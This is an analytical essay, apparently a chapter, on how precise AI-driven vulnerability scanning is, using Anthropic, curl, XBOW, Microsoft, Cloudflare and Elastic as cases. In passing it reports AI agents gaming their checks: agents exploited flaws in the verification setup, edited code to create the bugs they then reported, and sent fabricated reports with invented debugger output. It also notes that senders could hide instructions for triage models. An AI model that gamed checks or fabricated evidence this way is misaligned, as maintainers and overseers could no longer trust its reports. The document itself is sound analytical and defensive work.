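Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the suspected flaws they receive, decide whether each is real and how severe it is, and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this review. The table compares the totals for 2 November with those Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May.

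| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

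Anthropic calls the reported findings "disclosed". *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, points out that this means Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public.

Measured precision did not fall as the scan grew by 65%. Of the roughly 4,500 findings the firms reviewed between the two dates, about 96% were valid. That figure is approximate because the May totals cover only Mythos Preview, while the November totals include other models.

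Scanning new software can uncover new flaws, so the number of genuine candidates can increase along with the total, unlike in a growing police database. Anthropic had reported findings to 281 projects by May and to 680 by November. Newer models may also have made fewer mistakes.

False positives explain very little of the drop from 37,966 candidates to 629 patches. The firms rejected only 367 candidates and had not reviewed another 31,590. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged valid, which it attributes partly to limited capacity, and 4,458 reported findings had no known patch.

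In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The patched share of reported findings has since risen from 6% to 12%.

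Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details of a finding, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint. A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the finding since publishing the fingerprint, but not that the finding was correct.

### How many of the candidates are real?

The 94.2% applies only to the sixth of the candidates that the firms reviewed. If a share q of the other 31,590 is real, the precision of the whole scan is:

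precision = (6,009 + 31,590q) / 37,966

Overall precision is 15.8% if none of the unreviewed candidates are real and 99.0% if all of them are, though neither extreme is plausible. If half are real, precision is 57%. It falls below 50% only if fewer than 41% are real.

Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, so the firms did not review a random sample. If they had, the 94.2% would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on the same day as the May totals, Mythos Preview had rated 27% of its candidates high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Those candidates made up 92% of the ones reviewed (1,752 of roughly 1,900).

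Reviewers had therefore seen only about 150 of the 16,817 lower-rated candidates. Subtracting one set of May figures from the other suggests that about 94% of those 150 were valid, so nothing indicates that lower-rated findings were less reliable. But Anthropic does not explain how it chose the 150. If it sent the firms the most convincing ones, and only 40% of the remaining lower-rated candidates were real, the precision of the whole May scan would have been about 54%, well below the measured 90.8%. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining candidates would considerably narrow the range of plausible values for the scan's precision.

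Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, or about 20%, had been reviewed in early October. By 2 November the share had fallen to 17%, because the number of candidates had risen by almost 9,000 and the number reviewed by only a few hundred. Some of the increase in candidates may come from a change in which models' findings Anthropic counts.

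### What Anthropic counts as a true positive

The 94.2% is a precision, although Anthropic calls it a "true positive rate". The true positive rate t is unknown, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. A benchmark of known flaws, such as CyberGym, gives some idea of t. Anthropic says language models found under 20% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

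Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a valid finding as one that a firm has confirmed as real, including duplicates and "won't fix" findings. A duplicate is a flaw that someone had already reported. A "won't fix" finding is a bug that the maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because the faulty code normally never runs or the project does not promise protection against that kind of attack.

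This definition is reasonable for judging whether Claude understood the code, because a firm can reproduce a bug but cannot know what the maintainers will decide. It is less useful for predicting how much a scan will improve security. If 10% of the valid findings were duplicates and another 20% were "won't fix", only about 66% of the reviewed findings would be new flaws that someone intended to fix. Anthropic does not give either share. It describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

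Duplicates also become more common as more people search the same code, because they find many of the same flaws. Anthropic's total of reported findings fell from October to November, mainly because the company discovered that many were duplicates of others on its own list. Each duplicate may have correctly described a real flaw, so a perfectly accurate check of individual findings would not have removed them.

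Precision is lower if a finding counts as correct only when the flaw is as serious as the model indicated. In May, reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The second figure is the relevant precision for a company that repairs only serious flaws.

### VulnCheck's objections

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has criticised Anthropic's figures several times. Its commercial interest is a reason to check its arguments, but its counts come from Anthropic's public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the ledger about five months after the project's April launch. The ledger then had 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2 marked as duplicates. Garrity argued that withdrawn and duplicate entries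 outnumbering fixed ones cast doubt on Anthropic's precision figure, which was then 91.4%.

By Anthropic's definition, an entry can be withdrawn because the finding was wrong, because it duplicated a known issue, or because somebody edited its details, which creates a new fingerprint and a new entry. A withdrawn entry is therefore not necessarily a false positive. Comparing withdrawn entries with fixed ones is also misleading early on, because Anthropic can withdraw an entry at once, while a fix depends on the maintainers. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries were false positives, they would make up 9% of the ledger. But another 2,096 entries had gone to maintainers with no known fix, and some of those could also be false.

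Garrity also found mismatched totals. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while its ledger listed 202. The main ledger contained 82 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), while the separate CVE list contained 70. Anthropic's later discovery of many duplicates supports the complaint about record-keeping, but it does not show that the firms misjudged the findings they reviewed.

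Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If a flaw counts as genuine only when the maintainers also rate it high or critical, the precision of Claude's high and critical ratings in this group was at most 56%. Anthropic says maintainers often apply their project's own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a finding.

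The outside firms appear to agree with Claude much more often. In Anthropic's November dashboard, the firms and Claude gave the same rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. The firms confirmed 96% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical (1,373 of 1,430). In May, reviewers had confirmed only 69% of the valid findings with those ratings.

Claude may have become better at judging severity, but selection probably explains part of the increase. All 1,868 findings come from the ledger, which lists those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes severe ones. A finding that a firm had downgraded to low would be less likely to appear there, so the 96% figure cannot be applied to findings that no firm has reviewed.

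Waiting for review also makes correct findings less useful. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) describes an earlier case in which the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. In June, Garrity estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to work through. At the average pace since May, about 27 findings a day, the firms would need more than three years to review the candidates waiting in November, even if Claude added no more.

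### Fabricated reports and the end of curl's bounty

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, have published unusually detailed verdicts on the reports they receive. curl has more than 20 billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that a security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week and usually replied to each within an hour. Most reports did not describe a security problem and were quickly dismissed, and only a small fraction were vulnerabilities.

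Some of the reports were AI inventions. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes one that named a nonexistent function, reported a crash that does not happen and included made-up debugger output. The maintainers had to check such claims because they looked like evidence.

At the time, curl paid people who found real vulnerabilities. This works well when finding a flaw takes skilled people a long time, since they have little reason to submit weak reports. Once a language model could write a convincing report in minutes, people could submit many unlikely ones with little effort and hope that one was right. In effect, the bounty rewarded people for adding candidates with a very low base rate of real vulnerabilities. curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

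Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Language models also improved during those months, so it is unclear how much of the change came from ending the bounty. Stenberg adds that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months and that every one still involved AI to some extent. The reports were typically accurate but far too long.

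### Mythos's five "confirmed" flaws

On 6 May, curl's maintainers received a report produced with Mythos. It covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the other three were false positives because they concerned limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

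"Confirmed" meant only that the model had looked at the source code again before recording each finding. A second look by the same model is a weak check on whether it understood what curl promises its users.

By the maintainers' standard, one of the five findings was genuine, a precision of 20%. With so few findings, the long-run precision could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 72%. The same report described about twenty problems that the model classed as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. If every real bug counts as genuine, the precision of the whole report was close to 90%.

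The five findings are weak evidence about the precision of Anthropic's scan as a whole, though Garrity saw them as further reason to doubt it. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg notes that those tools had more bugs to find and that the easier ones were found first. Repeatedly searching the same code therefore lowers the base rate of bugs, which a scan can avoid by moving to new projects. An outside firm might also have accepted some of the three documented limitations as "won't fix" findings, which Anthropic counts as valid.

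Results were much better for some other software. According to Anthropic, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. The network company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity, and its team considered the false positive rate better than human testers'. Both companies are partners Anthropic selected, so their results may be no more typical than curl's.

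Mythos also missed vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg wrote on 24 August that the model was finding nothing more and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that AISLE had submitted 29 reports by the next day, six of which became CVEs. Fort's company sells the tool that found them. An empty list, like the absence of top-level alerts from OpenAI's monitor, is reassuring only if the tool's t is known to be high.

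### When correct reports overload the maintainers

Stenberg's post about Mythos attracted many more researchers to curl. AISLE (2026) reports that a large number of submissions followed and that the next release fixed 18 CVEs, a record for the project. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than anyone else, and praises the skilled people who back up its findings.

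Accurate reports can take more of the maintainers' time than fabricated ones. For every report, they must understand the suspected flaw and decide whether it is a vulnerability. Stenberg says this takes hours to days, and longer for better reports. Suppose the team needs one hour to dismiss a bad report and eight to handle an accurate one. If 5 of 100 reports are accurate, the work takes 135 hours. If precision rises from 5% to 90%, the same number of reports takes 730 hours, more than five times as long.

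This differs from monitoring AI agents, where false alarms take up most of the reviewers' time. The expected number of true flags, Npt, grows in proportion to N, as does the number of false ones. Even if f were zero, the maintainers would still have to handle every true report.

Other projects are under similar pressure. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. High and critical bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. The share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, which Anthropic links to the growing number of reports maintainers receive. Epoch AI (2026) found that there were more than 3.5 times as many high and critical CVEs across all software in June as in any month before Mythos Preview.

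In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, including grants for patching. TNW (2026) links the fund to flaws being found faster than maintainers could patch them. Patching grants address a different problem from automated filtering of reports before they are sent, which saves maintainers time only on the reports it removes.

On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. People had previously reported all suspected vulnerabilities privately through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform that curl now uses only for high and critical flaws. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that the main maintainers were overloaded and expected no relief for months.

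The change does not reduce the work for each report, but outsiders can now help assess flaws and write fixes. It also lets attackers see minor flaws before a patch is available. Stenberg considers this unfortunate but acceptable, since the most serious flaws stay private.

The new procedure depends on submitters not rating a serious flaw as minor. Stenberg considers the risk low because researchers almost never understate the problems they report. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI sometimes understates severity. Of 438 findings that Claude rated low or medium, the outside firms rated 38 (9%) high or critical. The true rate is probably lower, because Anthropic prefers to report severe findings, so the upgraded ones are more likely to be on the ledger.

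Curl's maintainers cannot ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if they refuse to issue a CVE for a real one, the finder can appeal and another organisation can issue it. They can, however, apply a stricter definition of a vulnerability. Many recent AI reports describe combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, or faults that a programmer would notice immediately. Stenberg intends to reject more of these on the grounds that they do not hurt any users.

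Curl's options can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, and some combinations will behave in ways the documentation does not mention. A model that tries enough of them can keep finding real discrepancies long after it has found most of the flaws that matter. Its precision then stays high if every discrepancy counts as genuine, but falls under the stricter definition, which counts only flaws that could hurt users.

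### Forty-five reports and two answers

The best evidence on the effect of definitions comes from a service that Anthropic launched in October. *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a fast track for projects that want findings directly from Anthropic's strongest models, without waiting for human review. Anthropic says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. One of curl's maintainers enrolled the project at the end of October.

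On 5 November, the scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email, about three months' worth of reports at the previous autumn's rate. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. It also sent 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs. The maintainers had not yet analysed these when Stenberg (2026) published their initial verdicts on the 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

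They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. It described correct code as unsafe, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. The four rows below use different standards for the same 45 reports.

| What counts as genuine | Number | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any real problem in the code | 41 | 91% |
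| A vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| A vulnerability with the severity the scanner gave it | 4 | 9% |
| A vulnerability of medium severity or above | 0 | 0% |

The definition of a genuine finding also changes the false positive rate f. Suppose, for illustration, that the scanner examined 1,000 suspicious places in curl's code, of which 10 contained vulnerabilities, 90 contained ordinary bugs and 900 were correct. If any real problem counts as genuine, the scanner wrongly flagged 4 of the 900 correct places, so f is about 0.4%. If only vulnerabilities count, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 990 places without one, so f is about 4%, roughly nine times as high for the same output.

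Both standards are valid. The 91% measures how well the scanner recognises faulty code, while the 11% measures how well it recognises a threat to curl's users, which is what Anthropic's email said the 45 findings were. The 91% is close to the 94.2% that Anthropic reports under its own broad definition. Since the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, the 91% is also modest evidence that many of Anthropic's unreviewed, lower-rated candidates describe real problems. But it comes from a single project, and the scanner may use different models or settings from the larger scan.

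Stenberg similarly described the reports as high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". In this batch, 80% of the reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with an average of 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026. The share that were vulnerabilities was below the year's average.

Curl's stricter definition may explain part of that difference. If five of the 36 ordinary bugs would have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities under the old standard, the scanner's precision would have been 22% instead of 11%. Precision figures from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable. The maintainers have a reason to prefer a narrow definition, because every CVE creates work for them and for everyone who uses curl. A company that wants to show what its model can find has a reason to prefer a broad one.

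The scanner supplied reproducers, which are short programs or instructions that trigger the suspected fault. A working reproducer proves that the code misbehaves, but not that an attacker could benefit, so better evidence in each report would not necessarily show whether the fault is a vulnerability. Similarly, Lean can check a proof but not whether the theorem was stated as intended.

The reports of 36 ordinary bugs were still useful to curl's maintainers, though many described theoretical problems that no user had encountered. Together with the five vulnerabilities, these bugs gave the maintainers 41 things to repair. The scanner had proposed patches for several. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

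Stenberg spread the 45 reports over several days to soften the effect on the team. By 18 November, 11 of the problems were still unfixed. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the scanner kept sending findings this trivial.

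## Filtering vulnerability findings before people see them

Curl's maintainers had to sort the scanner's 45 reports themselves, but the sender of a report can do much of that sorting first. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that sorting is now the work that matters. When Valsorda led the security team for the Go programming language, outside reports were precious because few people could find flaws. Now anyone can get a list of possible flaws from a language model, and the hard part is working out which are real.

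XBOW, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Elastic have each described a system that does some of this sorting automatically. Such a filter can pass false findings, which lowers precision, or discard real flaws, which lowers the true positive rate t. The number of findings left at each stage doesn't measure precision or t. If a filter reduces 10,000 findings to 100, all 100 could be false, and the other 9,900 could include hundreds of real flaws. The companies are also describing their own systems, and some sell the software involved.

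### Making the model prove the flaw

In a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt argued that vulnerabilities are so rare that most of the findings a model classifies as real will be false. Letting the model run commands does not solve this. One agent concluded that it had broken into a server and read the password file, but a misplaced quotation mark in its command had caused it to read the file on its own machine.

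XBOW's agents therefore must supply evidence that an ordinary program can check. Before an attack, engineers hide a long random string somewhere an outsider should not be able to reach, such as in a file on the server or in its database. If the agent returns the string, it must have got in somehow. A standard random identifier has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so false positives from lucky guesses stay negligible however many targets the agents attack.

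This lets XBOW repeat an attack many times. If an agent has a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give it a 95% chance. If a model judged the results instead and wrongly accepted 1% of failed attempts, 100 independent attempts on a server with no flaws would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false finding.

XBOW usually can't hide a string on someone else's website, so its program looks for an effect it can reproduce. For a flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database, the agent supplies two requests, one meant to make the database wait one second and the other five. The program sends both and times the responses. Dolan-Gavitt rates such checks as somewhat more prone to false positives than checks for a hidden string.

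Requiring stricter evidence also excludes some real flaws. To prove that a website exposes its files, an agent could supply a request that returns the server's password file, or a script that returns any file the checker names. Dolan-Gavitt expects more false positives from the request and more missed flaws from the script. For instance, a flaw that exposes only some files would fail the script test.

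An agent can also obtain a hidden string without finding a flaw. When the engineers left default passwords on their test servers, agents collected many strings by logging in as administrator. Agents also exploited mistakes in the checks themselves, as with the web address that consisted of a script. The engineers had also switched off a browser protection that keeps websites from interfering with one another, which let an agent rewrite the browser's history. Like a bug in Lean's kernel, such a gap produces false positives only once an agent finds it.

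XBOW applied the method to Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. It ranked about 25 million entries by how likely they were to be realistic web applications, then attacked each selected entry 100 times for each relevant type of flaw. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, of which 22 had received CVEs and most of the others were pending. It had yet to report about 650 more issues. Dolan-Gavitt promised "zero false positives" in the title but did not say during the talk how many reports the maintainers had accepted.

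Even if an agent really did retrieve a hidden string, it may not have found a vulnerability. Many programs for home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the device, so an agent can retrieve a string hidden in a file by using the program as intended.

Other flaws are hard to check automatically because checking them requires knowing what each user is allowed to do. For example, a website might let customers open each other's invoices by changing a number in the address. Engineers can hide a string in another user's private data by hand, then check whether an attack retrieves it. XBOW found a flaw in the project-management program Redmine this way. But the method works mainly for flaws that reveal secrets, not for those that let an attacker change data or crash a program.

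### Real flaws lost by Microsoft's filters

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialized AI agents. Some agents list suspected flaws in a program's code, and others argue for and against each one. The system then merges duplicates and, where the type of flaw allows it, builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw.

Microsoft tested MDASH on an unpublished driver in which it had planted 21 flaws. MDASH found all 21 with no false positives. This is good evidence that it can find flaws in code that was not in its models' training data, but weak evidence about its precision. Ordinary code has far fewer flaws for each suspicious-looking place, so the same false positive rate would make a larger share of the reports false.

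Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components and checked whether it found flaws that people had since confirmed. It found 96% of the 28 flaws in one component and all seven in the other. With so few cases, the long-run rates could plausibly be as low as 82% and 59%. The 96% depended partly on an add-on written for that component's file format. Microsoft cautions that these results do not show that MDASH will find future flaws at the same rate.

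In a larger test in June, MDASH succeeded on all but 52 of the 1,507 known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026). Microsoft traced each failure to the stage where the flaw was lost.

| Stage | Real flaws entering | Real flaws lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the code | 1,507 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Arguing for and against | 1,499 | 10 | 0.7% |
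| Building a working proof | 1,489 | 34 | 2.3% |

MDASH had found 44 of the 52 flaws, but a later stage dropped them, mostly because it could not build a proof. Proofs were hard to build for programs that accept only complicated inputs, such as fonts or video files, and for programs that were slow or difficult to set up. These obstacles don't make a flaw less dangerous, so requiring a working proof before anyone sees a finding improves precision but also filters out some real flaws.

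The losses are probably larger in ordinary use. CyberGym gives the system a short description of each flaw, and Microsoft counted any crash as a success, even one with a different cause. Every task also contains a flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure how often MDASH accepts a false finding.

Some of the ten wrong rejections came from poor explanations. In one case, the scanning agents correctly found a memory error but said only that it might occur if other code behaved in a certain way. The checking agents saw no way for that to happen and rejected the finding. A newer model named the exact line responsible, which the checking agents could then examine. When Microsoft reran the 52 failures with newer models, MDASH succeeded on 19 to 23 of them, depending on the models used.

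### Ninety-nine reports for six projects

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which Microsoft and GitHub used MDASH on open-source software. The companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 5% of the findings became reports.

A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a trial in which a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project.

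A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said just reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, the 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 to 2,000 hours, while the 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours. The supplied fixes save further time. A maintainer of Netty, another of the projects, said the difficulty is now in fixing flaws rather than finding them.

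By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes. If a fix counts as confirmation, precision was at least 56%, and it could be much higher because the maintainers may still have been working on the others. The share fixed is far above the 12% for Anthropic's reports, but all six projects in the pilot came from a GitHub program that funds open-source security, so their maintainers may have had more time for repairs.

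These figures don't measure how many real flaws the filtering discarded. If there were 3,000 raw findings and 10% of the discarded ones were distinct, real flaws, the pilot would have dropped about 290 real flaws, almost three times as many as it reported. Researchers could estimate the actual number by rechecking a random sample of the discarded findings.

### Cloudflare's two models

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the company scans its own code. An agent that suspects a flaw must say who the attacker is and what protection the flaw would defeat. This removes empty findings, such as a report that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it. The agent must also supply a test that demonstrates the flaw in the original code, because agents sometimes edited the code to make an attack work and then reported the bug they had created.

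An ordinary program checks that the files named in the finding exist. Another agent then tries to disprove the finding and is not allowed to report any of its own. Findings that pass both checks go to a second system, which merges duplicates and judges whether each flaw matters on Cloudflare's live network. The second system runs on a different model so that it can catch the first model's mistakes.

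| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the first system's checks | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding another scanner's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as misdirected or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

More than four-fifths of the findings the second system removed were duplicates. The first system's drop of about 8,700 also includes duplicates, as well as plausible findings that a person still had to reproduce, so it overstates the number of false positives.

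The table does not show how much the second model helps. Leaving duplicates aside, it removed 14% of the findings it received, some of which were real problems that posed little risk or belonged to another team. It may have found few outright errors because few remained, or because it made the same mistakes as the first model. Cloudflare reports how many findings it sent to its engineers but not how many they confirmed, so the precision of those 7,245 findings is unknown.

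The share of candidates rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to giving the scanning agents better information. A more lenient validator could also have produced this fall. Running the old and new validators on the same candidates would show whether the validator had changed.

Removing duplicates becomes riskier as the number of findings grows. Comparing each of 13,841 findings with every other would take about 96 million comparisons. If a model wrongly declared a match in 1 of every million, it would make about 96 false matches, and each could cause a real flaw to be discarded as a duplicate. Cloudflare avoids most of these comparisons by using an ordinary program to select a few similar findings for each new one, such as those involving the same files. A model then compares the new finding only with those. Similar findings are harder to tell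 apart than random ones, so the model's error rate per comparison will be higher.

Cloudflare also reruns any scanning agent that finds nothing, because an empty result often means something crashed. If the code has no flaws, each rerun is another chance for a false finding, which the later checks have to catch.

With an early version of Cloudflare's system, a single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. The several runs probably missed some too, so a single run's t was probably below 50%. Cloudflare does not claim to know how many flaws it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. The bugs the system found also tended to be simpler, so repeating the search helps less with subtle ones.

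### Elastic's triage of incoming reports

The software company Elastic filters vulnerability reports that outsiders send it. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. An AI filter run by HackerOne screens them first, and Claude analyzes those that pass. A separate Claude review assesses each report before reading the first analysis. For some reports, the system also tries the attack on an isolated copy of Elastic's software. Triage costs about $2 for a typical report, and a person makes the final decision on every report.

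The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 reports whose outcomes were already known. The other 15%, or about 115 reports, could be valid reports it rejected, invalid ones it accepted, or both. Elastic had tuned the system's rules on its full history of more than 3,300 reports. The 764 were probably among them, which would make them easier for the system to judge than new reports.

Elastic says that on a sample of 300 reports, accuracy rose from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68% over five rounds of tuning. These two figures do not determine how many valid reports the system loses. Each row of the table fits both final figures, assuming every report was either valid or invalid.

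| Share of reports that were valid | Valid reports accepted (t) | Invalid reports accepted (f) | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 4% | 80% |
| 25% | 68% | 11% | 75% |
| 30% | 88% | 18% | 70% |

Elastic does not state what share of the reports in the sample were valid, so the system could be rejecting more than half of the valid reports or only about one in eight. If 20% were valid, the system would be only four percentage points more accurate than a program that rejected every report.

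Giving the model the base rate for each type of report helped more than any other change. Elastic has historically accepted fewer than 10% of reports of some types and more than half of others. Suppose a report contains evidence that is ten times as common in valid reports as in invalid ones. If Elastic accepts 5% of reports of that type, the report has about a 34% chance of being valid, but if it accepts 50%, the chance is about 91%. These rates need updating as AI changes what people submit.

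A filter that is too strict also makes errors. When Elastic tested its rules on the full history, the system rejected too many valid reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser. The 300-report sample had contained too few such reports to reveal the problem.

Running the attack settles some disagreements. Elastic confirms about half of the reports it tries to reproduce this way. Others can't be reproduced, often because the reporter tested an old version, and some describe behaviour that Elastic intended.

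Elastic's filter also has to deal with people who want their reports to pass. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of the system adopted the report's own description of the problem without checking it. A dishonest sender could also hide instructions to the model in the text. Elastic therefore does not let the model reply to senders or close reports. The model's analysis goes to an engineer as an internal comment, although a manipulated analysis could still mislead the engineer. Elastic has used the system on new reports for several weeks and plans to publish its accuracy on them once it has enough data.

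## Which remedies hold up as the search widens

Running an attack or checking a proof in Lean works only where a program can test a candidate directly. Most checkers produce only a score or a verdict. These checkers have general remedies, but each remedy depends on conditions that may not hold in a wider search.

### Dividing the allowed error by N

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerable chance of any false positive in the whole search by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of any false alarm on ten million transcripts below 5%, engineers would need an f of 0.05 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 200 million. The limit holds even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

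The stricter threshold misses more genuine candidates, and how many more depends on how well the scores separate them from harmless ones. Suppose harmless transcripts have normally distributed scores, and bad ones have the same distribution shifted up by 4 or 6 standard deviations.

| N | f needed | Threshold, in standard deviations | t with a shift of 4 | t with a shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
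| 1 | 5% | 1.6 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 3.9 | 54% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 4.9 | 19% | 87% |
| 10 million | 1 in 200 million | 5.7 | 4% | 61% |

Once N is large, each tenfold increase raises the threshold by only about half a standard deviation. A monitor can therefore remain useful in a very wide search, but only if it separates the scores well.

Bonferroni makes sense when even one false alarm is unacceptable. It is usually a poor choice for transcripts, because a reviewer can dismiss ten false alarms in under two hours, and avoiding that work is not worth missing most of the misbehaviour.

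### Measuring a very low error rate

Engineers also have to show that a threshold achieves such a low f. If a checker raises no false alarms on n independent benign cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on f is about 3/n, found by solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Showing that f is below one in a million takes about 3 million benign cases with no false alarms, or about 4.7 million with one. Confirming the Bonferroni threshold for the ten million transcripts would take about 600 million benign cases with no false alarms.

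To estimate f, staff can run the monitor on ordinary traffic and review only the flags, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless. Counting any flag they cannot resolve as false makes the estimate too high, which is safer than making it too low. Estimating t has no equivalent shortcut because it requires known bad cases.

Independent transcripts are harder to get. If 3 million transcripts come from 300 projects, and the monitor tends to misread everything in certain projects, the data contain only about 300 separate chances to observe that mistake. Zero false alarms would show only that the mistake affects fewer than about 1% of projects.

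### Capping the share of false discoveries

Where some errors are tolerable, a cap on the false discovery rate is usually a better target than a ban on any error. The standard procedure dates from 1995 and is named after the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. Each candidate needs a p-value, which is the chance that a non-genuine candidate would score at least as high. As Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, set it out, the user sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

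p-value at rank k ≤ α × k/N

where α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The user then accepts the first k candidates. Here is the calculation for ten suspected software flaws with α = 10%.

| Rank (k) | p-value | Limit (0.1 × k/10) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | Yes |
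| 6 | 0.085 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |

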